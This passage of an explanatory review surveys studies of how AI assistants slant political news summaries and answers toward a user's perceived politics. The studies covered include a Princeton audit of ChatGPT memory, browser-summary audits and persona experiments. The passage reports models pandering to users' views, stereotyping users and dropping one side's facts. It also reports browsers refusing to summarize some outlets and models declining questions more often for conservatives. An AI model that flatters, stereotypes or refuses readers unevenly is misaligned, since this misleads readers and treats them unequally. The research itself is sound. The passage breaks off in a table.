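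The difficulty is deciding which views count as "reasonable". A low threshold produces false balance, in which a poorly supported claim gets the same space as a well-supported one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has, though they note the models of 2024 were bad at this. The format also sorts people into two camps. The summary above, for example, leaves out the view of a resident who wants the troops but thinks the governor should command them.

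Finally, an assistant could adapt only when a reader asks. Hall takes this position, and US government guidance he quotes similarly allows slant that is "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". Hall built a prototype that first gives a neutral answer and then offers a menu of ideological ones. He also sketches three designs for real chatbots, each with a drawback. An invitation at the end of an answer is easy to ignore, side-by-side answers make people read more than they wanted, and choosing a persona before the conversation is cumbersome when most conversations have nothing to do with politics. Someone also has to write the personas without caricature, and Hall suggests political groups could help or write their own.

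Adapting summaries only on request respects readers' preferences and avoids secretly guessing their politics. Readers may still get different accounts of the news, since they can ask for the same angle every day, but newspaper subscribers have always been in about the same position. The default summary can also give everyone the main views. However, it is hard to decide what counts as a request. A user who saved a libertarian perspective in the settings two years ago did ask for it, but may have forgotten. A loaded question, such as "Why is the president occupying Calder?", is even harder to classify.

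## Audits of AI products in real use

Much of the debate about tailored summaries concerns what an assistant could do to the news. To find out what assistants do now, researchers need the answers people actually receive, which are hard to get. In most audits of political content, researchers send questions to a model through an API, which lets a program query the model directly. This is cheap, and they can repeat a question thousands of times. But the API leaves out much of what surrounds the model in a product such as ChatGPT, including the developer's standing instructions and the memory of past conversations. These audits can therefore easily miss adaptation that depends on memory.

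Two audits from 2026 tested AI products. Researchers at Princeton switched ChatGPT's memory on and off in real users' accounts, which shows how much its answers depend on the user. A team in Warsaw and California compared news articles with three web browsers' summaries of them, which shows how the default summary changes a story.

### ChatGPT with memory on and off

Between October 31 and November 3, 2026, just before the midterm elections, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. Participants answered a survey about their party, ideology, voting plans and feelings toward each party, then installed a browser extension that sent a set of questions through their ChatGPT accounts and recorded the replies. The researchers never gave ChatGPT the survey answers, so any information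 it had about a participant's politics came from that person's account.

Political scientists chose the questions. Some were about where the Senate candidates stood on an issue such as corporate corruption, and others were requests for voting advice for someone who cared most about, for example, the cost of living. The rest covered the administration ("How have the tariffs affected the country?") and local election news ("What happened at Trump's Port Huron rally?"). A question about a rally is practically a request for a news summary, and the tariff question is close to one.

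The researchers asked each question four times from each account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary even when the settings stay the same, so with only one answer per setting, they could not have told an effect of memory from ordinary variation.

Two AI judges, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1, scored the slant of every answer from −3 (most Democratic) to +3 (most Republican). Each judge received all four answers to a question together, in random order and without labels showing which used memory. A judge that consistently leans left should have little effect on comparisons between answers to the same question, because it would lower all four scores by about the same amount. The blinding is less secure because an answer that mentions the user's job or an earlier worry reveals that it used memory, and a judge might then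 infer the user's politics too.

Suppose a participant asked about the troops in Calder, and the judges scored the two answers with memory −1.5 and −1, and the two without memory −0.5 and 0. An answer with memory differs from an answer without it by one point on average. But two answers with the same memory setting already differ by half a point, so only the remaining half point counts as an effect of memory.

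The real effect was much smaller. Answers with and without memory differed by 0.12 standard deviations more than chance would produce, or roughly 0.1 points on the judges' scale (p < 0.001). With memory on, answers also moved 0.10 standard deviations toward the participant's party (p < 0.05). Memory changed the slant most for news-related questions.

The 0.12 figure alone would show only that memory changes the slant of answers, which could mean pushing Democrats' answers to the right as often as to the left. The 0.10 figure shows that answers adapt to the reader's politics, but the statistical evidence for it is weaker. If memory did not tend to shift answers toward the reader's party, a result that large would occur by chance less than one time in twenty, compared with less than one time in a thousand for the 0.12 figure.

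### How much a tenth of a point is

The judges' scale is six points long, so a tenth of a point is less than 2% of its length. If the scores followed a bell curve, a shift of 0.10 standard deviations would move an answer from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. If Democrats' and Republicans' answers both shifted by that much, they would end up about a sixth of a point further apart, which nobody would notice from reading one answer.

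But the average change can be small even if some answers change a lot. Memory might shift every answer by a tenth of a point, or it might shift one in thirty by three points and leave the rest unchanged. We can't tell which from the averages alone, though the 0.12 figure is a clue. When repeated answers already differ by chance, a uniform shift pushes some pairs apart and others together, so the average gap grows by much less than the shift. To widen the average gap by a tenth of a point, memory probably has to move at least some answers much further than that.

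The two pairs of answers the center published do show large shifts. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy asked whom to support for the Senate. The judges rated the answer 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate, and they rated it −3. A Republican in Ohio asked about that state's race and gave prescription drug costs as the main concern. That answer scored −1.5 without memory and 0 with it. Researchers tend to publish their more vivid examples, so these pairs are weak evidence of how common such shifts are.

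The Ohio case also complicates the center's statement that personalized answers contain more partisan slant. On the judges' scale, the Republican's personalized answer was the neutral one. The 0.12 figure measures the distance between answers with and without memory, not their distance from the midpoint. Where the default leans left, adapting moves a Democrat's answer away from the midpoint and a Republican's toward it. Someone who favors adapting could count the Ohio answer as a success, but a better default would have given that neutral answer to everyone in Ohio.

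### Why the researchers point to emphasis

ChatGPT almost never told participants how to vote. The judges counted only 2 of its 576 answers to requests for voting advice as outright recommendations. Both came with memory on, which would happen by chance about one time in four. The researchers also measured length, the sources cited and which candidate came first, none of which required a judge. The Center for Information Technology Policy reports that answers with memory on were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often, but it found no substantial differences in sources or tone. It concludes that the slant seems to come from what the answers emphasize.

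This is an argument by elimination. If the slant does not come from endorsements, tone or sources, the most likely remaining explanation is the choice and weight of facts. A more direct test would be to list the facts in each answer and compare the lists with memory on and off. Still, the explanation is plausible. If it is right, real answers are slanted like the tilted Calder summaries, though much more faintly, and a reader who watched for loaded words and checked the links would find nothing wrong.

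An assistant that searches the web could adapt to a reader by fetching conservative outlets for one person and progressive outlets for another. The finding about sources suggests that ChatGPT did little of this, at least for these questions.

### How far the Princeton result goes

The audit covered one product for four days at the end of a campaign. Its participants were willing to install an extension and share their answers with researchers, so they may be unusual. They read every answer before sharing it and could hide any part. If they hid the most personal passages, the audit probably understates the effect of memory. The audit also doesn't capture how ChatGPT uses a user's name and approximate location, which can be available even with memory off.

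Some of the slant may have come from participants' own requests rather than from guesses about their views. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists custom instructions among the sources that memory can use, so a participant who had once asked for a libertarian angle might have received it for that reason. This is unlikely to explain much of the slant, because users explicitly ask for few of their memory entries, but the audit does not separate inferred views from requested perspectives.

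The Center for Information Technology Policy posted its results on November 9 on the site of its Algorithms+Elections Project and again on November 18 on its main blog. The second post repeats the headline figures of the first and is not independent confirmation of them. In both posts, the center calls the analysis preliminary, warns that the numbers may change and promises a more complete report with further experiments.

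### What browsers do to a news article

Knowing how an assistant summarizes news when it has no information about the reader makes it easier to judge the effect of memory. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) is the first large-scale audit of such summaries in real browsers. The researchers collected political articles from 15 US outlets, five each from the left, center and right, and had three browsers summarize them: Google Chrome (with Gemini), Microsoft Edge (with Copilot) and Perplexity's Comet. A script opened each page, used the browser's own summary function and saved the result. After discarding failures, the researchers had 13,777 articles and 41,331 summaries, one from each browser for every article.

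To measure accuracy, they had a language model compare each sentence of a summary with the article. On average, the article fully supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The other 14.7% contained something the article neither confirmed nor ruled out, which is often harmless, as when a summary adds correct background. Accuracy hardly varied with the outlet's politics.

Xia and colleagues also examined 880 sentences from 90 summaries by hand. Only nine sentences contained an invented claim, but each was in a different summary, so one summary in ten had one. Mistaken attribution was more common. A summary might merge what two people said and credit both with all of it. That can be a serious error in a story like Calder's, where it matters whether the governor or the shop owners said something.

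For slant, GPT-5.2 rated every article and summary on a five-point scale from very left to very right. On average, 30.8% of the slanted articles got a more neutral summary. The rate was 28.3% for left-leaning articles and 33.3% for right-leaning ones. Of the 8,381 neutral articles, 94.7% got neutral summaries, so about 5.3% acquired a slant. (The paper also gives a figure of 2.6%, which appears to be the average for each direction.) The browsers differed a good deal:

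| | Edge | Chrome | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences that the article supports | 88.3% | 76.6% | 83.4% |
| Summaries rated neutral (articles: 60.8%) | 74.8% | 67.9% | 62.7% |
| Left-leaning articles made more neutral | 34% | 30% | 21% |
| Right-leaning articles made more neutral | 53% | 28% | 19% |
| Pro-Republican articles made more neutral | 53% | 40% | 31% |
| Anti-Republican articles made more neutral | 24% | 24% | 20% |

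The second row is probably the safest guide to the overall effect. GPT-5.2 agreed with a human annotator on 80% of the texts in a small check, so it must have labelled some neutral articles as slanted. If it then labelled their summaries correctly, the browser would seem to have removed slant that was never there. Such errors matter less when comparing the overall shares of neutral texts. On that measure, Edge made a clear difference and Comet made very little.

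The 30.8% figure also means that more than two-thirds of slanted articles did not get a more neutral summary. Giving everyone the same summary of a slanted article will usually pass the slant on, so the choice of sources remains important even when the summarizer adds little slant of its own.

### Why praise for Republicans faded more than criticism

The browsers softened 41.2% of articles favorable to Republicans but only 22.6% of those hostile to them. For Democrats the two rates were nearly equal, at 34.9% and 33.3%. This looks like bias against Republicans, so Xia and colleagues read a sample of 20 articles and their 60 summaries to check.

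They found that articles often praise a party through flattering framing, selective emphasis or one-sided quotation, which a summary can easily drop. Criticism tends to be the substance of the article, so a faithful summary has to keep it. This would make praise fade faster than criticism for both parties, so it cannot explain why the gap appeared only for Republicans. For that, they point to a difference in the articles. Anti-Republican articles were usually about the criticism and little else. Criticism of Democrats was often a side theme in an article praising Republicans, and a summary can leave out a side theme more easily than the main point. In the full dataset, 27% of anti-Democratic articles were also pro-Republican, but only 14% of anti-Republican articles were also pro-Democratic.

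This is a reasonable partial explanation, though 20 articles is a small sample, and the researchers say that it accounts for the pattern "at least partially". Xia and colleagues think that Edge, however, may tone down pro-Republican material more heavily than pro-Democratic material. Edge normally opens by offering a "clear, concise summary", but it replaced "concise" with "neutral" in 6.6% of its summaries of pro-Republican articles and 1.9% of those of pro-Democratic articles.

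The percentages can also mislead about the overall effect. The sample contained 4,203 anti-Republican articles and 835 pro-Republican ones, so although the browsers softened a smaller share of the anti-Republican articles, they still removed more hostility than praise. By the paper's counts, the summaries from all three browsers were slightly less negative about Republicans, on average, than the articles were. A Republican reader could fairly complain that the browsers softened a larger share of the favorable articles, but not that the summaries as a whole treated the party worse than the articles did.

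### Slant that the scoring could miss

GPT-5.2 scored each summary on its own, without the article, so it could detect loaded words but mostly not missing facts. A calm summary of Calder that reported the order, the cost and the lawsuit would probably count as neutral even if it left out the burned police cars. The accuracy check also misses omissions, because it tests only whether the article supports each sentence in the summary. So the study is better evidence that browsers remove partisan language than that they choose facts fairly.

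The researchers noticed a few effects of selection and order. One article opened with firefighters having brought a fire under control, but its summaries began with the fire breaking out, which made the same facts more frightening. Overall, summaries reduced anger for 56.1% of the articles that expressed it, but introduced fear for 11.7% of the articles that expressed no fear, often by keeping the threat and cutting the context that softened it.

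Some of the slant may come from cues on the page, such as the outlet's name. Among summaries of neutral articles from right-leaning outlets, 9% leaned right and 1% leaned left. For neutral articles from left-leaning outlets, 6% leaned left and almost none leaned right. The articles may also differ in ways that the scoring missed. The browsers consistently refused to summarize pages from Breitbart and ZeroHedge, so the researchers had to drop both sites. Readers who rely on those sites would get no summary, and the study's averages don't reflect this.

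The study describes only the default summary, so its findings are not evidence about adapting to readers. Every article went into a fresh conversation, all requests came through a single US internet address, and the browser had no reader's political history to use.

### A study that found a Democratic lean

*When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*, by Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh, reached a less reassuring conclusion about defaults. It is a short student paper from a 2025 conference, but it uses 20,344 articles, more than the browser study. The articles were published between 2019 and 2024 and cover abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. The researchers asked four models to summarize each article in three ways, aligned with Democratic views, aligned with Republican views and neutral.

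They then measured which partisan version the neutral one resembled more, using a classifier, a program that learns to sort texts into groups. The harder it is for the classifier to tell two sets of summaries apart, the more alike they are. The paper's polarization index is the difference between two such comparisons:

$$P = \mathrm{diff}(D_{\text{Dem}}, D_{\text{Neutral}}) - \mathrm{diff}(D_{\text{Rep}}, D_{\text{Neutral}})$$

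Here $D$ is a set of summaries, and $\mathrm{diff}$ is how well the classifier separates two sets. If the classifier separated Democratic from neutral summaries 81% of the time and Republican from neutral ones 85% of the time, $P$ would be −4%, and the neutral summaries would be closer to the Democratic ones. The average $P$ was negative on every issue, from −2.05% for LGBTQ+ rights to −3.63% for guns. The most negative single value was −9.49%, also for guns.

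One of their examples is an article about hoax calls reporting shootings at schools in New Mexico. The default summary said, in nearly the same words as the Democratic version, that the incidents showed an urgent need for stricter gun laws. The slant is obvious, but the models were PaLM 2 and three small open models from 2023, all several generations old. The researchers also prompted the models directly, whereas Xia and colleagues used the summary functions that browser users get.

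The studies can disagree without either being wrong, because they compare the default summary with different things. Xia and colleagues compare it with the original article, so they record no change if both lean left equally. Vijay and colleagues compare it with summaries in which the model imitates each party, so they may record a Democratic lean in the same summary. Their polarization index also depends on how good those imitations are. If the Republican summaries are caricatures and the Democratic ones are moderate, even a balanced default will look more like the Democratic ones, and the index cannot distinguish this from a real slant.

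The two studies agree more on individual issues than in their overall findings. When the browsers slanted neutral articles about abortion, immigration, or gender and diversity, they more often slanted them to the left. On immigration, for instance, 10% of neutral articles got left-leaning summaries and 2% got right-leaning ones. The studies conflict most clearly on guns, where Vijay and colleagues found their strongest Democratic lean but the browsers neutralized left-leaning articles more often than right-leaning ones (36% against 28%). An overall average can therefore look balanced partly because leans on different issues cancel out.

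### What real accounts cannot isolate

The Princeton design has a great advantage over laboratory tests because it uses real accounts, histories and answers. But switching memory on brings in everything ChatGPT remembers about a user at once. If a Republican farmer in Iowa gets a tariff answer that stresses soybean exports, ChatGPT might have chosen that emphasis because of the user's party or because the user grows soybeans. The answer is arguably better in the second case, yet a judge could give it the same score for slant in both. The audit shows that answers moved toward users' parties, but it cannot show how much of the movement was a response to their politics.

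Researchers could apply that design to the browsers by having Democrats and Republicans summarize the same article in their own browsers, with personalization on and off, and listing which facts each summary kept. This would fill a gap by testing adaptation on actual news summaries and in products other than ChatGPT, whose results may not carry over to Gemini or Claude. For now, many researchers are cautious. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that a team auditing chatbots' election answers, which includes the political scientist Adam Berinsky, thought it too early to draw definitive conclusions about systematic bias or accuracy. Berinsky still advised voters to be wary of treating AI as a neutral source.

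Even a better field audit would struggle to separate the effect of a farmer's party from the effect of being a farmer, because real people's politics are correlated with their jobs, towns and interests. Persona audits, which send the same request under simulated identities, can change one cue and hold the rest fixed, but they test invented users instead of real ones.

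## Experiments that change only who seems to be asking

Lazovich (2023), in *Filter bubbles and affective polarization in user-personalized large language model outputs*, told ChatGPT-3.5 that a user was a Democrat or a Republican and then asked it about politicians and news outlets. The answers were more positive about the user's side. In the most contrasting pair of answers about Donald Trump, only the Democrat's mentioned his two impeachments. Researchers have since run similar tests on about thirty newer models, using personas who state their party, reveal it in an argument or never mention it. In nearly all of these tests, answers shifted toward the user's side. The size of the shift varies greatly, partly because the tasks differ widely, and few of them resemble summarizing the news.

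### Simulated users who argue their case

*AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026) reports the most elaborate of these tests. The researchers had a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, play the user in long conversations with ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) and with Grok, xAI's chatbot. The simulated users had five political identities, from a populist right-wing activist to an anti-establishment progressive. Each identity had a confrontational, a curious and a sympathetic version, making 15 users. They discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety, and the researchers repeated every combination 100 times. The users never named their ideology, but they argued for it at length, which gave the chatbots ample evidence of it.

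One measure was which news outlets the chatbots recommended. The two conservative identities received 95% of Grok's recommendations of outlets that the ratings company AllSides places on the right, and the two liberal identities received 81% of its recommendations of outlets on the left. ChatGPT also sorted outlets by the user's politics, but its midpoint was further left than Grok's. By contrast, Princeton's audit of real accounts found little sign of such sorting in the sources ChatGPT cited.

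The second measure was agreement. The researchers told each simulated user to debate until it had convinced the chatbot or decided it never would, then end the conversation with a code word indicating which. By this test, the chatbots came to agree with the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations, according to the abstract of *AI Pandering*. The researchers also scored how similar each reply was in meaning to the user's message, with 1 being a perfect match. The score rose by only 0.0016 per turn, so ten more turns would add less than 0.02. It is also hard to interpret, because a reply that rebuts a message point by point can still score quite high.

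For the third measure, the researchers followed each conversation with the same factual questions. They asked the chatbot to rate from 0 to 100 how confident people can be that global warming is man-made, that the 2020 elections were secure and that vaccines don't cause autism. The ratings varied with the user's politics. When the chatbots answered similar questions in words, though, only the election answers clearly varied. When asked whether many illegal immigrants voted in 2020, ChatGPT gave the most conservative users a flat "no" about 60% to 70% of the time, compared with over 85% for centrists and liberals. Otherwise it tended to hedge, for instance by acknowledging "concerns" before saying that investigations had found no evidence. Its answers about the main cause of global warming and about whether vaccines do more harm than good were practically the same for everyone.

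Of the three measures, the factual questions are the closest to a news summary, and they produced some of the smallest effects. ChatGPT's answers to them changed where it could hedge without saying anything false, as the tilted summaries of Calder do, which suggests that adaptation should be expected in similar cases.

ChatGPT also adapted outside politics. It gave the most liberal identity 39% of its health-food and vegan restaurant recommendations, compared with 20% under an even split, and gave the most conservative identity 66% of its recommendations of George Orwell. The users' instructions didn't mention food, so the restaurant result looks like stereotyping.

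### How much the simulated arguments prove

The agreement figure is the most striking of these results and the least trustworthy, because the simulated user both spent a dozen messages trying to win the assistant over and decided when it had given in. Somebody who wants to know what happened in Calder doesn't usually try that long to persuade the assistant, and doesn't get to make that decision.

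The user's temperament also seems to have affected what counted as giving in. Bisbee and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT pandered most to confrontational users, but in four of the five political groups, those users announced agreement least often. Either ChatGPT gave in to them less or they were harder to satisfy, and the code words aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Many of the positions were also easy to accept. The populist's instructions included the belief that questioning elections is a legitimate democratic act, and the mainstream liberal's included the belief that US elections are secure and well run. A chatbot, like most people, could agree with both without contradicting itself.

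The researchers did rule out the possibility that the simulated users had drifted toward the chatbot's position and mistaken this for the chatbot agreeing with them. GPT-4o reviewed the conversations and judged that the users kept their original position in the great majority of them. Bisbee and colleagues also describe their estimates as an upper limit, because real people express their politics less clearly and consistently than DeepSeek does when it plays an activist.

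To see whether anything similar happens outside the laboratory, the researchers used WildChat, a public collection of about 838,000 English-language conversations between real people and older ChatGPT models. They found only 39 users who called themselves liberal and 3 who called themselves conservative, too few to compare directly, so they counted partisan vocabulary instead, using 60 pairs of terms such as "undocumented worker" and "illegal immigrant". They scored each side of a conversation from −1 (only liberal terms) to +1 (only conservative terms) and excluded conversations in which the user had asked for a particular perspective.

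Across 7,674 political conversations, a one-point difference in the user's score was associated with a 0.32-point difference in ChatGPT's. The scale spans two points, from purely liberal to purely conservative vocabulary, so ChatGPT's score would differ by about 0.64 between users at opposite ends. Repeating the other person's term is partly a way of being understood, and it need not change which facts an answer contains. But a summary that called the Calder deployment an occupation because the question used that word would be taking a side.

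### One sentence about the asker

Törnberg and Schimmel reduced the cue to a single sentence. In April 2026 they gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, questions from three political questionnaires and collected 30,990 responses. They asked the questions with no introduction, with the opening "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", or with the same opening for a "progressive Democrat". The largest set of questions came from Pew Research Center surveys, and for these they could check whether a model's answers were closer to those of real Democrats or real Republicans.

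The first column of figures below covers the 500 Pew questions that divide the parties most, with the range across the six models. The second covers the 30 most divisive questions, for which the researchers had the models say which answer the asker wanted to hear.

| Who is asking | Model's answer closer to Democrats' | Model says the asker wants the Democratic answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 70–77% | 75% |
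| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

The conservative introduction cut the Democratic share by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model, and all six ended up closer to Republicans on most questions. The progressive introduction added only 10 to 17 points. Törnberg and Schimmel also calculated the average distance between the models' answers and each party's, and by that measure the rightward shift was eight times as large as the leftward one.

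A ceiling effect probably explains much of this asymmetry. A model that already sides with Democrats on three-quarters of the questions has little room to move further left. Törnberg and Schimmel support this explanation by noting that the models that leaned furthest left at first also moved furthest right (a correlation of 0.80). If the models had firm left-wing commitments, they argue, the most left-leaning ones should have moved least. But the correlation is based on only six models, and if a conservative cue moves every model to roughly the same position, the ones that start further left have to move further, whatever the reason.

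The eightfold ratio also doesn't hold for other kinds of cue. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested models with loaded wording and loaded premises instead of a stated party. On a five-point scale, broadly liberal cues moved answers by 0.74 points on average, and cues from the opposite side by 0.23. How lopsided the adaptation looks evidently depends on the cue and on where the researchers set the baseline.

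### Who the models think is asking

Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the version with no introduction was never neutral, because the models were already inferring who was asking. When asked to describe the likely asker, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of 353 answers, often citing the multiple-choice format. They also predicted that this person would want the Democratic answer nearly as often as a declared progressive would (last column of the table).

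Other evidence in the same paper suggests that this result explains only a small part of the left lean. Introducing the asker as a university researcher changed the answers very little, as expected if the models already assumed that. But so did introducing the asker as a retiree, an "ordinary American" or a student doing homework. The largest of these shifts was 0.035 on the distance scale, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican on the same questions. If the models leaned left mainly to please academics, the retiree should have received noticeably different answers. The models do seem to infer who is auditing them, but most of the default lean would probably remain if they didn't.

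These are all survey questions, which limits what they reveal about news. The models had to give a "view" by choosing a letter, and it is easy to read "As a conservative Republican" as a request to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that some of the shift is almost certainly due to such instruction-following, but they doubt that it explains everything. People who ask what happened in Calder want an account of events, which has no equivalent of switching from option A to option D.

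### Newer models and other cues

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested some newer models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. They wrote 2,700 short user biographies that varied in ideology, race, gender, age and education, and placed each one before standard election-survey questions. Stated ideology had the largest effect on every model they analyzed, and the other four characteristics had very little. On the five-point scale, the gap between the answers for liberals and for conservatives was 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna, compared with 0.83 to 1.48 for models with publicly available weights. Newer commercial models therefore still adapt their answers, but seem to do so less.

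Some models sometimes declined to answer. Claude Haiku 5.5 initially refused 17.9% of the questions that came with a biography. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable answers to only 59% of them, even after retries, and failed to answer conservatives more often than liberals. An assistant that summarized a story for one party's supporters but refused to do so for the other's would be treating its readers very differently, even if the summaries themselves were not slanted.

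The same study also tested the effect of wording without any biography. The researchers wrote pairs of questions that differed only in their loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the open models and 4.2% for the three commercial ones. Most of the commercial reversals came from GPT-6 Luna, which switched sides in 20.9% of its multiple-choice pairs. These reversals don't involve a memory feature, so switching memory off wouldn't prevent them.

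Real conversations give weaker hints. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 US students use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 queries each, few of them about politics. For each of ten topics, such as immigration or taxes, the researchers then asked either Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 Mini to explain one possible government policy, once with the student's conversation history and once without. The students saw each pair of explanations in random order and rated from 1 to 4 how well each one matched their views.

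The history alone made no significant difference to how closely the explanations matched the students' views. Each model was also asked to guess the student's politics, and the students rated the guesses. They rated Claude's guess at least somewhat accurate in 45% of cases and GPT-4.1 Mini's in 71%. When a guess was very accurate, the match was better by about a quarter to half a point than when the model made no guess. So mirroring increased only when the model could tell what the student thought. With 38 people, this can't establish that the guess caused the mirroring, since students whose politics were easy to guess may have differed in other ways, such as having discussed the policies in question.

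Much of the change also did not favor anyone. Students rated the two explanations differently in 48% of pairs, even though the average match barely moved. A history full of homework and recipes can change what a model writes without making the text more agreeable.

*The Amplifying Mirror* (2026) offers a possible explanation of how a guess about a user's politics affects a model's answer. It finds that in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, partisan identity corresponds to a particular direction in the activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Pushing the activations along that direction reversed the model's stance on political prompts, and the model sometimes invented politicians and organizations to match. This is good evidence that such a mechanism exists in one small model, but it doesn't show how far an ordinary user's hints would push a large commercial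 one.

### Experiments closer to the news

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, asked ChatGPT for actual news. They set up new accounts and gave them typical Republican or Democratic opinions on guns, abortion, diversity programs and vaccination, through either custom instructions or memory. After 20 messages against diversity programs and 10 expressing worry about vaccines, ChatGPT had stored neither opinion in memory, so the researchers had to tell it to remember them.

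When asked for three ways to improve America, ChatGPT gave answers that followed the persona. With custom instructions, the Republican's included finishing barriers on the border, and the Democrat's included automatic voter registration and clean energy. But when it was asked for three news articles from March 2025, its choice of stories had no visible connection to the persona, and its descriptions were mostly alike. The exception was the end of the Gaza ceasefire. Three of the six headlines about it named Israel as the side that broke the ceasefire. Two of these went to the Democrat, one to the account with no stated views, and none to the Republican. Six headlines are far too few to establish anything, especially as ChatGPT's choice of news changed a lot from one day to the next, but they illustrate how adaptation could appear in the framing of a story even when everyone gets the same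 stories.

Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this properly in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. They used GPT-4.1 to write 450 short news items, each containing evidence for both sides. In one, stricter air-quality rules lead to a 22% rise in new renewable energy projects and a 12% rise in manufacturers' compliance costs. Thirteen models then commented on each item in up to 200 words. Some prompts described the user as a type of voter, such as "Faith and Flag Conservatives", some gave a first-person opinion with no identity attached, and others included both or neither. Three AI judges scored each comment from −10 (left) to +10 (right) and noted whether it left out one side's facts.

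The description alone moved all thirteen models toward the politics it suggested, by up to 9 points. In these cases the user had expressed no opinion about the story, so the model had to infer what such a person would probably think, as an assistant does when it acts on an inferred view.

The share of comments that left out one side's facts also rose, from 9% without any cue to 20% with a description of the user, 28% with a stated opinion and 39% with both. This is the most direct evidence so far that models produce the kind of tilt found in the Calder summaries. The descriptions also caused large shifts in slant with fewer of these visible faults than stated opinions did, so a reader might have more trouble noticing the shifts.

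Some models responded more to a description of the user than to the opinion the user stated. When a user described as a "Committed Conservative" expressed a left-leaning opinion, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B still moved about 7 points to the right. The models that responded most to a description tended to respond least to a stated opinion (a correlation of −0.76). A developer who tested only for agreement with stated opinions could therefore pass a model that stereotypes its users.

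However, the prompt could reasonably be read as a request to tailor the comment without saying so. It included instructions to give an opinion on the article and not to mention the user's background, and it described the task as "providing an analysis for a user whose background is provided below". The judges' scores also had a correlation of only 0.63 with human ratings on a sample of 100 comments. Neither Fu and colleagues nor the other researchers ran the most direct test, which would be to request a plain summary of a given story while changing only the reader.

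### Why real accounts show so much less

In Princeton's audit, ChatGPT's memory moved answers toward real users' parties by a tenth of a standard deviation, which is tiny compared with a swing of 28 to 62 percentage points. The studies used different models, questions and scales, so no calculation can fully reconcile their results, but several differences between them would shift the results in the same direction.

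Part of the gap comes from how researchers count. Suppose that on a ten-point scale of support for the Calder deployment, the typical Democrat is at 2 and the typical Republican at 8. A model that moves from 4.9 to 5.1 has hardly changed its answer, but it now counts as closer to Republicans instead of Democrats. Enough of these small moves can produce a dramatic percentage of switched answers. In Törnberg and Schimmel's data, the conservative cue brought answers only 0.081 closer to Republicans' on average, on a distance scale from 0 to 1. That is still a substantial shift, but a much less dramatic one than the percentage suggests.

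The cues are also far stronger in the experiments. A persona audit typically puts the user's politics next to the question, with little other text. A real account might contain a recipe, a cover letter and one complaint about property taxes. Jain and colleagues' results suggest that this difference matters a great deal, since mirroring increased only when the model inferred the user's politics accurately, and Claude often couldn't. Simulated users also tend to be committed partisans, while a sample of real users includes people with mild or mixed views. The small average shift in real accounts may therefore include larger shifts for the users whose politics ChatGPT could infer.

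The type of question probably matters as much as the cue. The largest shifts appear when researchers ask a model for its view, a choice between fixed options or a comment on a dispute. The shifts are mostly smaller when the question has a factual answer, as with ChatGPT's replies about vaccines and Karadal and Keküllüoğlu's request for news. Many of Princeton's questions were about candidates' positions or recent events, which leave a model less room to agree with the person asking.

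Developers may also have reduced the problem in newer models and in the instructions that products give them. The smaller gaps for Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna are consistent with this, but both are small commercial models, and Macmillan-Scott and colleagues could not identify the cause. Developers can't simply train models to ignore the user, however. Fortune (2025) reports that MIT researchers who studied 16 million chatbot responses about the election concluded that models "can be sensitive to steering", and that it may be hard for models to be both responsive to users and neutral. Cen, one of the researchers, suggested starting with a fairly generic answer and letting the user shape it through conversation.

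The Princeton figure is the better estimate for a typical ChatGPT user. The persona audits may be better for people who more closely resemble the simulated users, such as someone whose custom instructions include "I'm a conservative Republican", at least when a question invites an opinion.

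## Experiments on how the framing of a summary affects readers

Apart from the objection about consent, the case for or against slanting a summary toward its reader's politics depends on how this affects the reader's opinions and knowledge. Experiments give fairly good evidence that an accurate but one-sided summary shifts opinions a little. They give much less evidence on whether matching the slant to the reader's politics has any further effect, because researchers have mostly assigned versions at random.

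### One history lesson in four versions

The most relevant experiment used history instead of news. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,912 US adults and preregistered their plan before collecting the data. Participants read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and about student protests in 1968 that demanded courses on the history and culture of students of color.

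Each participant got one of four versions, one from Wikipedia and three written by GPT-4o. For the default AI version, the researchers told GPT-4o to act as a historian and teacher. For the liberal and conservative versions, they gave it a set of political opinions drawn from survey data. All three AI versions were factually accurate. After reading about each event, participants answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

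The table shows the average score for each version and the difference from Wikipedia, first for all readers and then by readers' ideology. The figures in brackets are in standard deviations.

| Version | Average | All readers | Liberals | Moderates | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | – | – | – |
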